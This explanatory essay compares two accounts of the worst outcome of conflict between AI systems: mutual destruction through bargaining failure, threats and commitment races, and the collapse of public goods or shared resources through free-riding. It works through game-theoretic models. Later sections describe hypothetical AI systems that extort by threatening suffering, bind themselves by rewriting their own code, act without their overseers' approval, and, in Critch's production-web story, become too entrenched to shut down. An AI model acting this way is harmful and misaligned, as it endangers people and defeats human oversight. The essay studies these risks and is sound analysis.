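# Mutual destruction or undersupplied public goods: two accounts of the worst outcome of conflict between AI systems

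## Free-riding, bargaining failure and the outcomes they produce

AI systems have begun to act for particular people, companies and governments, and they increasingly meet AI systems that act for somebody else. Cooperative AI is the study of how such systems can reach results that leave all parties better off. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed the name and a research programme that borrows heavily from game theory, economics and political science.

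Two kinds of failure recur in this research. AI systems may be unable to agree on how to divide some benefit, and then fight or carry out threats against each other. They may also each rely on the others to cooperate, until a shared resource collapses or nobody produces a benefit that everyone wanted. Writers disagree about which of these is the catastrophe to prepare for, and the dispute is harder than it needs to be because they use the words "conflict" and "social dilemma" for both.

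### Games with mixed motives

Game theory describes an interaction by its players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of choices. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, whether or not money is involved. Dafoe and colleagues sort games by how far the players' interests agree. In games of pure common interest, whatever helps one player helps the others, as with two robots that move stock for the same warehouse. In games of pure conflict, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. All other games are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. This is by far the largest group. If two players have two choices each and rank the possible results from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. War is also a mixed-motive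 game, since both sides would usually prefer the same settlement without the fighting.

An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no player can gain without another losing. An outcome off the frontier is wasteful, because some other outcome would help at least one player and harm none. An outcome on the frontier can still be unfair, since one player may take everything.

The other basic idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. An equilibrium need not lie on the Pareto frontier, and in the prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium lies off it.

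### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

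Suppose the players are two states, cooperating means disarming, and defecting means building weapons. If the other state disarms, a state gets a payoff of 0 by building and −1 by disarming. If the other state builds, it gets −2 by building and −3 by disarming. Building is therefore the better choice whatever the other state does, so both build and end up with −2 when they could have had −1. Each state knows what cooperation would look like, but cooperating is not in its interest.

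Chicken takes its name from a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Clifton's payoffs are these:

| Chicken | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1 dares** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Here the best choice depends on what the other driver does. Daring gives a driver 1 instead of 0 if the other swerves, but −10 instead of −1 if the other dares. The game has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which they dare. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random, and with these payoffs each dares one time in ten. On average, they then crash once in a hundred meetings and each gets −0.1, which is worse than if both always swerved. Drivers can also crash without choosing at random, if each expects the other to swerve.

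Neither driver in Chicken wants a crash, and a driver who knew that the other would not swerve would do so. The difficulty is settling who gives way. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) isolates this difficulty in what it calls a bargaining problem, which is a game with several equilibria on the Pareto frontier over which the parties have conflicting preferences. In its simplest example, two people want to attend a concert together. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1; if both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each; if they go to different concerts, both get nothing. Neither would gain by breaking an agreement to attend the same concert. They can still fail to coordinate, because reasonable principles favour different choices. Bach gives the largest total, while Stravinsky is best for whoever does worst. A coin toss gives them 3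 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs, a standard proposed by the mathematician John Nash. Two companies that separately train negotiating systems on different principles of fairness could deploy systems that insist on different outcomes.

### What the parties would have had otherwise

A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if negotiations fail. For the concert-goers it is zero, because each spends the evening alone. Two states that dispute a territory may go to war if talks fail, in which case each state's expected payoff is the value of the territory times its chance of winning, minus its losses from fighting.

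The disagreement payoff can differ from the no-interaction baseline, which is what each party would have had if they had never dealt with each other. A buyer and a seller who walk away from a sale return to the baseline, but a victim who refuses a blackmailer ends up below it if the blackmailer carries out the threat. Stastny and colleagues measure the benefit of an agreement "relative to the status quo", which is close to the baseline but can differ from it, since a status quo may already include years of hostility.

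The baseline matters because a table of payoffs doesn't show it. Adding 2 to every number in the Prisoner's Dilemma above gives each player 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 2. No player would choose differently, so in game theory this is the same game. Yet two defectors seem to have suffered a loss in Clifton's version and only to have missed a gain in the shifted one. Deciding which description is right requires knowing what the players would have had if they had not interacted.

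### Two causes

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. A flood wall is the textbook case, and early warning of epidemics comes close. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, a pasture or an underground reservoir, is a shared stock that anyone can draw on, but each user's take leaves less for everyone else, and overuse can exhaust it. The temptation not to cooperate is much the same in both cases, because anyone who contributes to a public good or limits their use of a shared resource bears the whole burden and gets only a share of the benefit.

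Both get the name "social dilemma", and so do other things. Clifton takes a formal definition from the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache. Write R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the payoff of mutual defection, T for the temptation payoff of defecting against a cooperator, and S for what that cooperator gets. The game is a social dilemma if:

- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
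- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being the lone cooperator;
- 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being the victim;
- either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear).

The Prisoner's Dilemma meets all four conditions, and both greed and fear give players a motive to defect. Clifton also lists Chicken, where the only motive is greed, as a classic social dilemma. The Chicken payoffs in his table narrowly fail the third condition, which requires 2R to be strictly greater than T + S, because both are zero. The version of Chicken in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) meets all four conditions. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1.

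The term "social dilemma" therefore covers both a stand-off between two drivers and an overfished lake, so it is clearer to name the mechanism. A free-riding failure is a loss caused by each party gaining from leaving the burden of cooperation to others. A bargaining failure is a loss caused by the parties not settling on one of several mutually beneficial agreements.

The game used to model a situation does not settle whether the problem is free-riding or bargaining failure. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns 2018) treats both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken as games that can underlie a tragedy of the commons, in which users ruin a shared resource by each acting in their own interest. Suppose two farmers share an irrigation channel. Each would like the other to clear it, but would rather do the work alone than lose the water. Their payoffs match Chicken, but each wants to free-ride on the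 other's work. A better test is whether each party would gain by breaking a specific agreement if they already had one. If so, the problem is free-riding. If each would keep it, but they disagree about which agreement to have, the problem is bargaining.

Real cases often involve both free-riding and bargaining failure. Dafoe and colleagues describe pandemic preparation as agreeing on a fair enough division of the investment between countries that differ in their exposure and ability to pay, which is a bargaining problem. They also describe the pressure on countries in a crisis to renege on promises to share supplies, which is much closer to free-riding. A treaty can fail because countries disagree about the division, before any of them has had a chance to break a promise.

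### Two outcomes

Free-riding and bargaining failure can each lead to either of two outcomes. In the first, forgone gains, the parties end up roughly where they would have been without each other but miss a benefit they could have had. In the second, they lose things they already had or would have had, and end up worse off than if they had never interacted. When this happens to all sides, it is mutual destruction.

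| Cause | Forgone gains | Destroyed value |
|---|---|---|
| **Free-riding failure** | A public good that nobody builds | A fishery that collapses |
| **Bargaining failure** | A deal that the parties never strike | A war |

Discussions usually compare war, where bargaining failure leads to destruction, with an unbuilt public good, where free-riding prevents something from being created. Because these cases differ in both cause and outcome, comparing them cannot show that bargaining failure is the more dangerous cause. Destruction could be worse than failing to create something, whatever the cause. Two other cases would help to separate these explanations, but they tend to be left out. Free-riding can destroy a fishery without any hostility, and most failed negotiations end without a deal but with nothing destroyed.

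A forgone gain can be large. If each country waits for another to pay for a vaccine, people die of the disease, and their deaths are no less bad because nobody attacked them. Which column the fishery belongs in depends on the baseline. A village that would otherwise have had the lake to itself ends up worse off when its neighbours arrive, but boats that could fish there only because access was open may come out ahead if they took good catches for years before the stock gave out.

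*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" for any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is not on the Pareto frontier, while acknowledging that others use the word more narrowly. Its examples include lawsuits, warfare, the depletion of a natural resource and a race to the bottom in legislation. All four cells of the table are conflict in this sense. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which is about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), defines "costly conflict" in nearly the same way, as an outcome to which all the agents involved prefer some alternative. It includes the inability to make binding promises among the causes, with the Prisoner's Dilemma as the standard example.

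The broad definition is useful because system designers want to know about every avoidable loss, and inefficiency can be calculated. But a finding that AI agents "end up in conflict" may then mean that they emptied a simulated lake or that they launched simulated missiles. The definition also excludes some cases that many people would call conflict. If one driver in Chicken terrifies the other into swerving, the payoffs are 1 and −1, which is on the Pareto frontier. By this standard, extortion counts as conflict only if it fails and the extorter carries out the threat.

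### How researchers study these failures with learning agents

Much of the experimental work uses multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions in an environment, often a simple video game, and receives a numerical reward for some of them. Over millions of steps, it shifts towards whatever has earned it more. MARL puts several agents into one environment, each learning to raise its own reward. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a game named Gathering, in which an agent earns one point for each apple it collects and can fire a beam that removes the other agent for a while after two hits. Firing earns no points, but the agents became much more aggressive where apples were scarce or where a hit kept the rival away for longer. Because no single action in such a game counts as cooperating or defecting, the researchers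 sorted whole patterns of behaviour into peaceful and aggressive ones, played them against each other, and checked whether the resulting scores met the four conditions for a social dilemma. A game that meets them is called a sequential social dilemma, and Gathering met them as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Experimenters commonly summarise MARL runs by the average return, which is the reward per episode averaged over agents and episodes.

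The two causes can occur together in one of these games. Stastny and colleagues built a grid world in which two agents can pick up a coin together. This yields the largest total reward but favours one of them. The less favoured agent can sometimes take a coin alone instead. An agent that cares about equal shares will regard this as fair compensation, but a partner that learned to maximise the total has reason to treat it as cheating and punish it.

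## The case that mutual destruction is the worst outcome

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research organisation that works to reduce risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks) from advanced AI. Its researchers have argued that war and executed threats between AI systems are the catastrophe to prepare for. According to Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, the centre's primary concern is the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced AI agents. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges describes a broader danger that he calls catastrophic bargaining failure, in which every party ends up much worse off than it would have been under a negotiated agreement. He imagines a stand-off between AI systems, like the Cold War, that ends in nuclear war, or in something worse if weapons have advanced by then. The possible results he lists include human extinction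 and outcomes worse than extinction.

These writers also consider free-riding. In his 2020 agenda, Clifton uses "cooperation failure" to cover destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. The centre emphasises war and threats because they can leave the parties far worse off than if they had never interacted, and because its researchers doubt that greater intelligence would prevent them.

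The danger arises mainly between parties of comparable strength. A single dominant AI system would have nobody to fight, and Clifton accepts that such a world looks safer from conflict at first sight. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the theory of war to people and AI systems, but leaves out systems that vastly outmatch people, because the stronger side would then lose almost nothing by fighting. The difficult question is why two capable parties would enter a war that both lose.

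### Why there is always a better deal

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) begins with the puzzle of why rational parties would fight when both would be better off with the same settlement and no fighting. An explanation of such a war has to show what stopped them from agreeing beforehand, not only that each hoped to win.

In his model, two states, North and South, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, North takes everything with probability *p* and South takes everything otherwise, and each side suffers losses from the fighting whoever wins. North's expected payoff from war is *p* minus its own losses, so it will accept any larger share. South's is 1 − *p* minus its own losses, so it will also accept any share larger than its payoff from war.

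If *p*, North's chance of winning, is 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to North and 0.3 to South. Both sides prefer any split that gives North between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two costs. If war cost each side 0.2, the range would run from 0.4 to 0.8. More destructive weapons should therefore make peace easier to find, and anyone who fears mutual destruction has to explain why these weapons might not have that effect.

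### Private information

Now suppose that North does not know how much South minds fighting. South may be resolute, with a war cost of 0.1, or reluctant, with a cost of 0.3. North thinks there is a 25% chance that South is resolute. North makes a single demand, which South either accepts or answers with war. A resolute South will let North have up to 0.7, and a reluctant one will let it have up to 0.9. North has two sensible choices:

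- It can demand 0.7. South accepts whether it is resolute or reluctant, and North gets 0.7.
- It can demand 0.9. A reluctant South accepts, while a resolute one fights and leaves North with 0.5. North's expected payoff is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8.

A rational North demands 0.9 and accepts a 25% risk of war. Compared with the safe demand, North gains 0.1 on average and South loses 0.15. The 0.05 difference is the expected waste from fighting.

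North would stop gambling if it thought South was at least as likely to be resolute as reluctant. If it put the chance of a resolute South at 25%, it would also stop if war cost it more than half the value of the prize. But even a terrible war can be worth risking if it is unlikely enough. If North put the chance of a resolute South at 1%, it would still do better to demand 0.9 of the prize even if war would cost it 19 times the prize's value.

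South could announce that it is resolute, but North would learn nothing, because a reluctant South would say the same to get the smaller demand. Fearon proves that when such talk costs nothing, it changes neither North's demand nor the risk of war, at least as long as North does not choose its demands at random. Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, carry more information, but they can also bring war closer. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

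The two sides may also disagree about who would win. If North and South each gave themselves a 70% chance of victory, each would insist on at least 0.6 of the prize, and no split could satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they can disagree like this only if one has information the other lacks. Before their war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance. Japan had much better intelligence, but it could not explain how it meant to win without spoiling the plan.

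Torges doubts that AI systems would agree even if they had no secrets. Each would start from its own assumptions about how others behave, which might come from a neural network's random initial settings or from accidents of its training. No rule of rationality picks out one set of assumptions as correct, so one system could believe its threat was credible while the other took it for a bluff. Goldstein expects similar trouble between people and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and such a war would have no precedent.

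Private information about the costs of war cannot explain every disaster, though. In the model, South fights only if it expects more from war than North's demand would leave it, which is never less than 0. North can end up in a ruinous war by mistake, but South never chooses a war that it expects to be ruinous for itself.

### Deals that would not hold

A deal may also fail because the parties cannot trust each other to keep it. Fearon compares the problem to that of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to prevent it.

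Suppose that North wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first, 0.45 if South attacks first, and 0.6 if both attack at once. Both sides prefer a split of 0.6 and 0.4 to a simultaneous attack, which is worth 0.5 to North and 0.3 to South. But a surprise attack is worth 0.65 to North and 0.45 to South, so each would break the agreement. No other split would help, because the shares needed to keep both sides peaceful add up to 1.1, more than the whole.

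These are the incentives of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Since each side would gain by breaking an existing agreement, the problem is closer to free-riding than to bargaining failure, even though it ends in war. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim may not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts that this has caused many wars by itself, since the European powers were at peace before July 1914 with the same military technology. He thinks it more often narrows the bargaining range, which makes other problems harder to solve.

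A shift in power creates a different problem of trust. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) studies a state that expects its rival to grow stronger. Suppose the prize now yields an income every year, North's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year, and war would permanently destroy a fifth of the prize. If South fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of the original income each year. If it waits, it will have to concede what North could then win by fighting, which is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and it will keep 0.28. If South cares enough about the future, it attacks now. North would like to promise restraint, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was strong.

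If North's chance of winning will rise by Δ and war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, a very patient South prefers to fight when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. When war destroys a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. When war destroys half or more, no rise is large enough. Goldstein expects sudden shifts in power between people and AI systems, because capabilities can jump as developers add data and computing power, and because AI systems may improve themselves. Such shifts could make war more likely, but under Powell's condition nobody has a reason to start a preventive war that would destroy nearly everything.

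The parties may also be unable to divide the prize, as with a throne or a holy site. Fearon thought this a possible explanation of war but rarely a convincing one. Powell argues that it is not a separate explanation, because the parties could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. A lottery that gave North the prize with probability 0.6 would be worth 0.6 to North and 0.4 to South, and each would save the 0.1 it would have lost by fighting. Clifton describes a version in which two countries trust the same war simulator, run one simulated war and give the territory to the winner. The loser would still have to accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which is of little use if the loser can go to court anyway.

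### Incompatible commitments

Both problems of trust would disappear if parties could bind themselves to keep their agreements, but then they could also bind themselves to demands. In the first example, North and South know the odds and each other's costs. If North binds itself to accept no less than 0.65, and South no less than 0.4, either demand alone would permit a deal that both prefer to war. Together the demands come to 1.05, more than the whole, so war follows. Neither side can back down, so the costs that kept the peace in the earlier examples no longer prevent war, however high they are.

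In a 2022 essay on conflict between AGIs, Clifton treats incompatible commitments as a central way rational agents could end up in a catastrophic conflict. Each party has to choose its demand before it knows what the other has committed to, and a firm demand works well if the other turns out to be flexible. If each expects the other to give way, both hold firm and the result is disaster, as in the game of Chicken.

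The pressure to commit early can turn into what the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called a commitment race, in which each driver wants to be the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window in view of the other. Clifton points out that being able to watch each other has mixed effects. Countries that monitor each other closely are likely to notice an attempt to build a doomsday device, but a driver has more reason to throw the wheel away if the other can see it happen.

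An AI system might hold such a commitment without anyone choosing it. Torges suggests that a system could learn to reject offers below its own standard of fairness because this protected it from exploitation during training, or because it imitated people who behave that way. He compares the differences between separately trained systems to those between human cultures in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from students at Western universities were usually 42–48%, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies that paired people from different cultures found less cooperation, but he regards this as weak evidence, since people may simply distrust strangers.

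Torges also considers the reply that parties could fight a limited war and then resume bargaining. They often could, but very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments might make that impossible.

### Spite and other conflict-prone preferences

The parties discussed so far care only about their own payoffs. Clifton adds that some agents may have preferences that make them more willing to fight. A spiteful agent values harm to others, an unforgiving one would rather punish forever than accept a settlement it dislikes, and a risk-seeking one likes the gamble of war.

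In the bargaining model, mild spite narrows the range of splits that both sides prefer to war. If North and South each subtract half of the other's payoff from their own, the range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63, because each now gets some satisfaction from the other's losses in war. If each cared as much about hurting the other as about its own gain, no split would be better than war for both.

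Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely but worries about milder ones, because a narrower range makes bluffs, broken promises and incompatible demands more dangerous. He suggests they might arise if developers repeatedly keep the agents that score best relative to their opponents, since an agent can then survive by lowering its opponents' scores, even if its own score falls somewhat too. Taylor raises the related possibility that training a model to resist exploitation would also make it more inclined to punish excessively, and she proposes experiments to test this.

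### Threats and suffering

War destroys things as a by-product of the fight over the prize. An extorter chooses a harm precisely because the victim would hate it.

Carrying out a threat also hurts the extorter, as Clifton points out. It uses up resources and may bring retaliation or prosecution, and by then the victim has already refused. An extorter may still do it because it bound itself in advance or because it wants others to take its next threat seriously. Fearon similarly describes states that fight destructive wars for the sake of reputation. Human law limits how people can bind themselves, since it typically does not let a person arrange to go to prison for failing to carry out a threat. An AI system that could bind itself by modifying its own code would not need the law to enforce its commitment.

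Extortion could lead to astronomical suffering because extorters threaten what their victims want to prevent. Many people care deeply about preventing suffering, and an AI system that acts for them would make concessions to prevent it. The more weight the system gave to suffering, the better a target it would be. An extorter that knew this would have a reason to threaten to create suffering on as large a scale as its technology allowed. If the victim refused and the extorter carried out the threat, the result could be worse than if neither system had ever existed. For people who give great weight to suffering, it could also be worse than extinction.

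Under a proposal called surrogate goals, developers would build an AI system that responds to threats of some harmless act, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it responds to threats against what its overseer values most. Clifton presents this as a way to limit the damage when extorters carry out their threats.

The argument rests more on how bad the outcome would be than on how likely it is. Mutual destruction requires several powerful systems, at least one of them willing to extort, a victim that refuses, and an extorter that carries out its threat. Taylor gives no estimate of how likely this is. She hopes to measure traits such as spite and vengefulness in present models, but is fairly uncertain whether the results will apply to far more capable ones, because researchers cannot yet simulate the high-stakes situations that matter.

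### Intelligence as a safeguard

Goldstein observes that war is destructive, so most conflicts end without it. More intelligent agents may not avoid war more reliably, though, because the parties in the bargaining model are perfectly rational and still fight.

Torges imagines the Cuban Missile Crisis with a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev. Each could foresee the consequences of every possible settlement, but like the concert-goers, they would still prefer different ones. If they agreed to choose by a rule, they would have to bargain over the rule. Torges accepts that very capable systems might reason their way to a standard that both found fair enough, but he sees no guarantee that developers would end up with such systems.

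The objection is stronger where the problem is private information. Clifton suggests that AI systems could make copies of themselves and let others inspect them, which no government can do. In the earlier example, a resolute South would prove that its war cost was only 0.1, and a South that offered no proof would reveal that it was reluctant. North would demand 0.7 from a resolute South and 0.9 from a reluctant one, and neither would fight. This solution fails if the proof would also expose a weakness or a secret weapon, although an agent might disclose its information only to a party that had bound itself not to misuse it. Two systems could also build a joint successor whose only goal was to carry out their treaty.

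Clifton gives several reasons why AI systems might still fight. A system in a race with rivals might not have time to make itself transparent. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could redesign themselves or examine each other. And expensive simulations might be the only way to learn how willing very complex systems are to fight. The first two reasons apply mainly to a period of transition, so the objection is more convincing for mature systems than for the first powerful ones. Proving one's intentions also does little to prevent incompatible commitments, because a party may have to commit before it knows what the others have done.

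### Human overseers as a safeguard

An AI system is aligned, as the term is used here, if it tries to do what its overseers want. If in doubt, such a system would ask them before starting a war, and hardly any overseer would approve a war that both sides were bound to lose.

Torges replies that the governments of the United States and the Soviet Union were arguably aligned with human values in 1962, since both would have considered total nuclear war a moral catastrophe. Either would probably have preferred complete surrender to such a war, yet they still came close to one. Asking an overseer can correct a system's misunderstanding of what its overseer wants, but it does not settle a dispute between two overseers who want different things. If North's AI system asked whether to demand 0.9, its overseer would have a good reason to say yes, because on those numbers the chance of a better deal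 is worth a 25% risk of war.

A system that stops to ask its overseers may also lose its chance to strike or commit first, so overseers who fear this may give it authority in advance. By the time they reconsider, a commitment may already be binding. They may also rely on the system's advice about how to bargain, so mistakes in its early reasoning could shape what they approve. Clifton proposes an "overseer's manual" on the kinds of reasoning about commitments that people should encourage or discourage in their AI systems, and he thinks it may be best to avoid some kinds altogether at first.

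Alignment would remove some of the danger. If a system became spiteful by accident and its operator disapproved, a fully aligned system would want to get rid of the trait. Taylor therefore expects technical work on such traits to matter most for systems that are not fully aligned. Alignment would do much less to prevent wars that begin when a system makes a calculated demand or a rash commitment for someone who wanted a better deal.

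Torges would rather developers solve the problem before they deploy their systems. Developers know less than their future systems will about who would gain from a particular arrangement, so they have less to quarrel over. They could agree on features that make their systems compatible, or build a single system together. They would still have to choose among several arrangements, and each might prefer a different one. In a close race, each developer might settle on its own design before seeing the other's.

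## The case that undersupplied public goods and depleted commons are the worst outcome

Other writers fear a catastrophe that, unlike the wars and executed threats described so far, requires no attacker. People, companies and AI systems each act in their own interest, each does a little harm or leaves a little good undone, and together they ruin something they all depend on. Nobody has to be spiteful or misinformed, and every AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asked.

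One argument for worrying more about free-riding than bargaining failure is that rational parties free-ride by default. Each prefers to leave the work to others, so they neglect a public good or ruin a commons unless something prevents free-riding. They go to war only if something keeps them from reaching a settlement, since they would prefer one to fighting.

### Why nobody contributes

Economists study free-riding with the linear public goods game. Each of *N* players receives *e* tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a number α, which is greater than 1 but less than *N*, and divides the result equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. If player *i* contributes *cᵢ* tokens, that player's payoff is

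πᵢ = (*e* − *cᵢ*) + α(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / *N*

The first term is what the player kept, and the second is an equal share of the enlarged pool.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a public goods game in which seven players each start with 20 tokens. Contributed tokens are multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among all seven, so each player gets about 0.23 from every token contributed. The giver loses 0.77 on each token, whatever the others do, while the other six gain 1.37 between them. A player who cares only about their own payoff gives nothing. If all seven do this, each ends with 20 tokens, although each would have had 32 if everyone had given everything.

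An agreement to give everything would not hold by itself. If six players honored it, the seventh could keep its 20 tokens, collect 27 from the pool and end up with 47 instead of 32. A smaller group could also gain by cooperating. Five players who gave everything would have about 23 tokens each even if the other two gave nothing, but any of the five would do better by dropping out.

Larger groups make the problem worse. With seventy players and the same multiplier, a token returns only 0.02 to its giver. Higher stakes help in Fearon's model of war, where a more destructive war leaves more settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, but they do not necessarily solve the public goods problem. In the seven-player game with a multiplier of 6, full cooperation would leave everyone with 120 tokens instead of 20, yet each contributed token would still return only 0.86 to its giver. A selfish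 player gains by giving only when the multiplier exceeds seven, the number of players.

Real people start out less selfish than this. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that in earlier experiments cooperation tended to begin fairly high and decline as the game went on.

### How five users empty a lake

If nobody contributes in the public goods game, the players only miss a gain, but overusing a commons can also destroy something that was already there. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, five fishers decide privately and at the same time how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good.

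The fishers can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100. Over twelve months this yields 600 tons, or 120 each. (They could get 650 by emptying the lake in the last month.) If they take everything in the first month, they get 100 tons, or 20 each, and catch nothing in the remaining eleven months.

Suppose each fisher has agreed to take 10 tons, and one takes 11. The 49 tons left in the lake grow to only 98, so the group has to catch two tons less the next month to restore the stock. If all five share that cut, the fisher who broke the agreement gains 0.6 tons overall, and the other four each lose 0.4. If all five take an extra ton, each has to give up two tons the next month.

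A known final month makes things worse. Nobody has a reason to leave fish in the lake in month twelve, so the five will split whatever is there. In month eleven, a ton left in the water becomes two, but the fisher who left it gets only a fifth of that, so it is better to catch it now. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, and selfish fishers who follow it empty the lake at once. A sole owner would not, because the owner would get both tons.

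The fishers can avoid collapse when nobody knows which month will be the last. A fisher who trusts the other four to go on taking 10 tons each can expect 120 tons over a year from doing the same. Taking everything the others leave in the first month would yield only 60. But the fishers have to keep trusting each other every month, and one who expects the others to empty the lake gains nothing by holding back.

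### Resources that AI agents share

People sometimes refrain from overusing shared resources only because it is inconvenient. Hammond and colleagues argue that AI could remove technical, legal and social barriers that now keep people from pursuing their own interests at everyone else's expense. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so its user could choose one later and cancel the rest. Assistants that constantly moved their users' savings to the best available account could cause a run on a bank. Companies may also use AI agents to manage or draw on communication networks, roads and natural resources. Hammond and colleagues warn that without some way of governing the agents, these resources could quickly run out or become inaccessible to all but a few powerful users.

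*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples that differ in how much damage they could do. In one, a team of agents uses up the daily allowance its organisation gave it for a piece of online software. In the other, agents that trade energy or manage an electricity grid draw on the same reservoir or transmission line until they exhaust or overload it. The allowance resets the next day, but a reservoir may take years to refill.

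Such a failure is hard to catch by testing each agent alone or checking each decision. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes agents that share an energy reserve. Each withdrawal can be a reasonable response to what one agent needs at that moment, and the harm comes only from the total.

These examples show how AI agents could spoil a commons, but none of them is a catastrophe for humanity. A catastrophe requires a resource that people cannot live without and users that nobody can stop.

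### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes such a case in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, technology companies develop software that can do almost all of the work of managing a business. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so companies in nearly every industry adopt the software. The most automated ones, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other until they need nothing from companies outside their network, which Critch calls the production web.

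Regulators lose track of the web because its companies pay each other in digital currencies that leave no paper trail. The companies are also hard to sue, since they flood the market with very cheap goods and consumers seem to benefit. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too closely tied to people's basic needs to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, which people need and machines do not.

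Critch retells the story with some details changed, but the ending stays the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks and governments keep up for longer, but some countries use looser rules to attract companies, and stricter countries have to relax their own rules or decline in importance. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. He therefore doubts that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would be enough, and he wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well.

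Critch's fastest version is especially useful for comparing the two kinds of failure. AI-run organisations persuade every nuclear-armed country to give up its nuclear weapons, using armed drones to pressure some of the leaders. Three of these organisations then start covering the planet with factories, and they divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors to avoid fighting each other. They fortify their sectors in case of a later war, but people die even though the organisations have solved the bargaining problem for the time being. Critch doesn't think depletion is the only danger, though, and the same post includes stories of accidental wars between automated defence systems.

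Companies could let the air become unbreathable even though their owners need to breathe. A company whose AI system served its owners would spend some of its enormous wealth on protecting the air, and the cost might be small compared with what it produced, but no company can protect the atmosphere alone. Each board may also tell its AI system to act without the board's approval, because consultation is slow and rivals have stopped doing it. This is a free-riding failure because every board might prefer that all of them slowed down, but each would gain by breaking an agreement to do so.

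That reply works only while the AI systems still serve their owners. Once they do not, losing the oxygen does not harm the companies. People have then lost control of AI, which is a different problem from users ruining a resource they all need. The production web begins as a commons problem and ends as a loss of control, and Critch relies on familiar market forces, without data, to explain the change.

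*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar decline with less emphasis on natural resources. Even if each AI system does what some person intends, competition may lead people to rely on AI more and more, until they have handed over so much power that society no longer responds to human feedback.

### Races between developers

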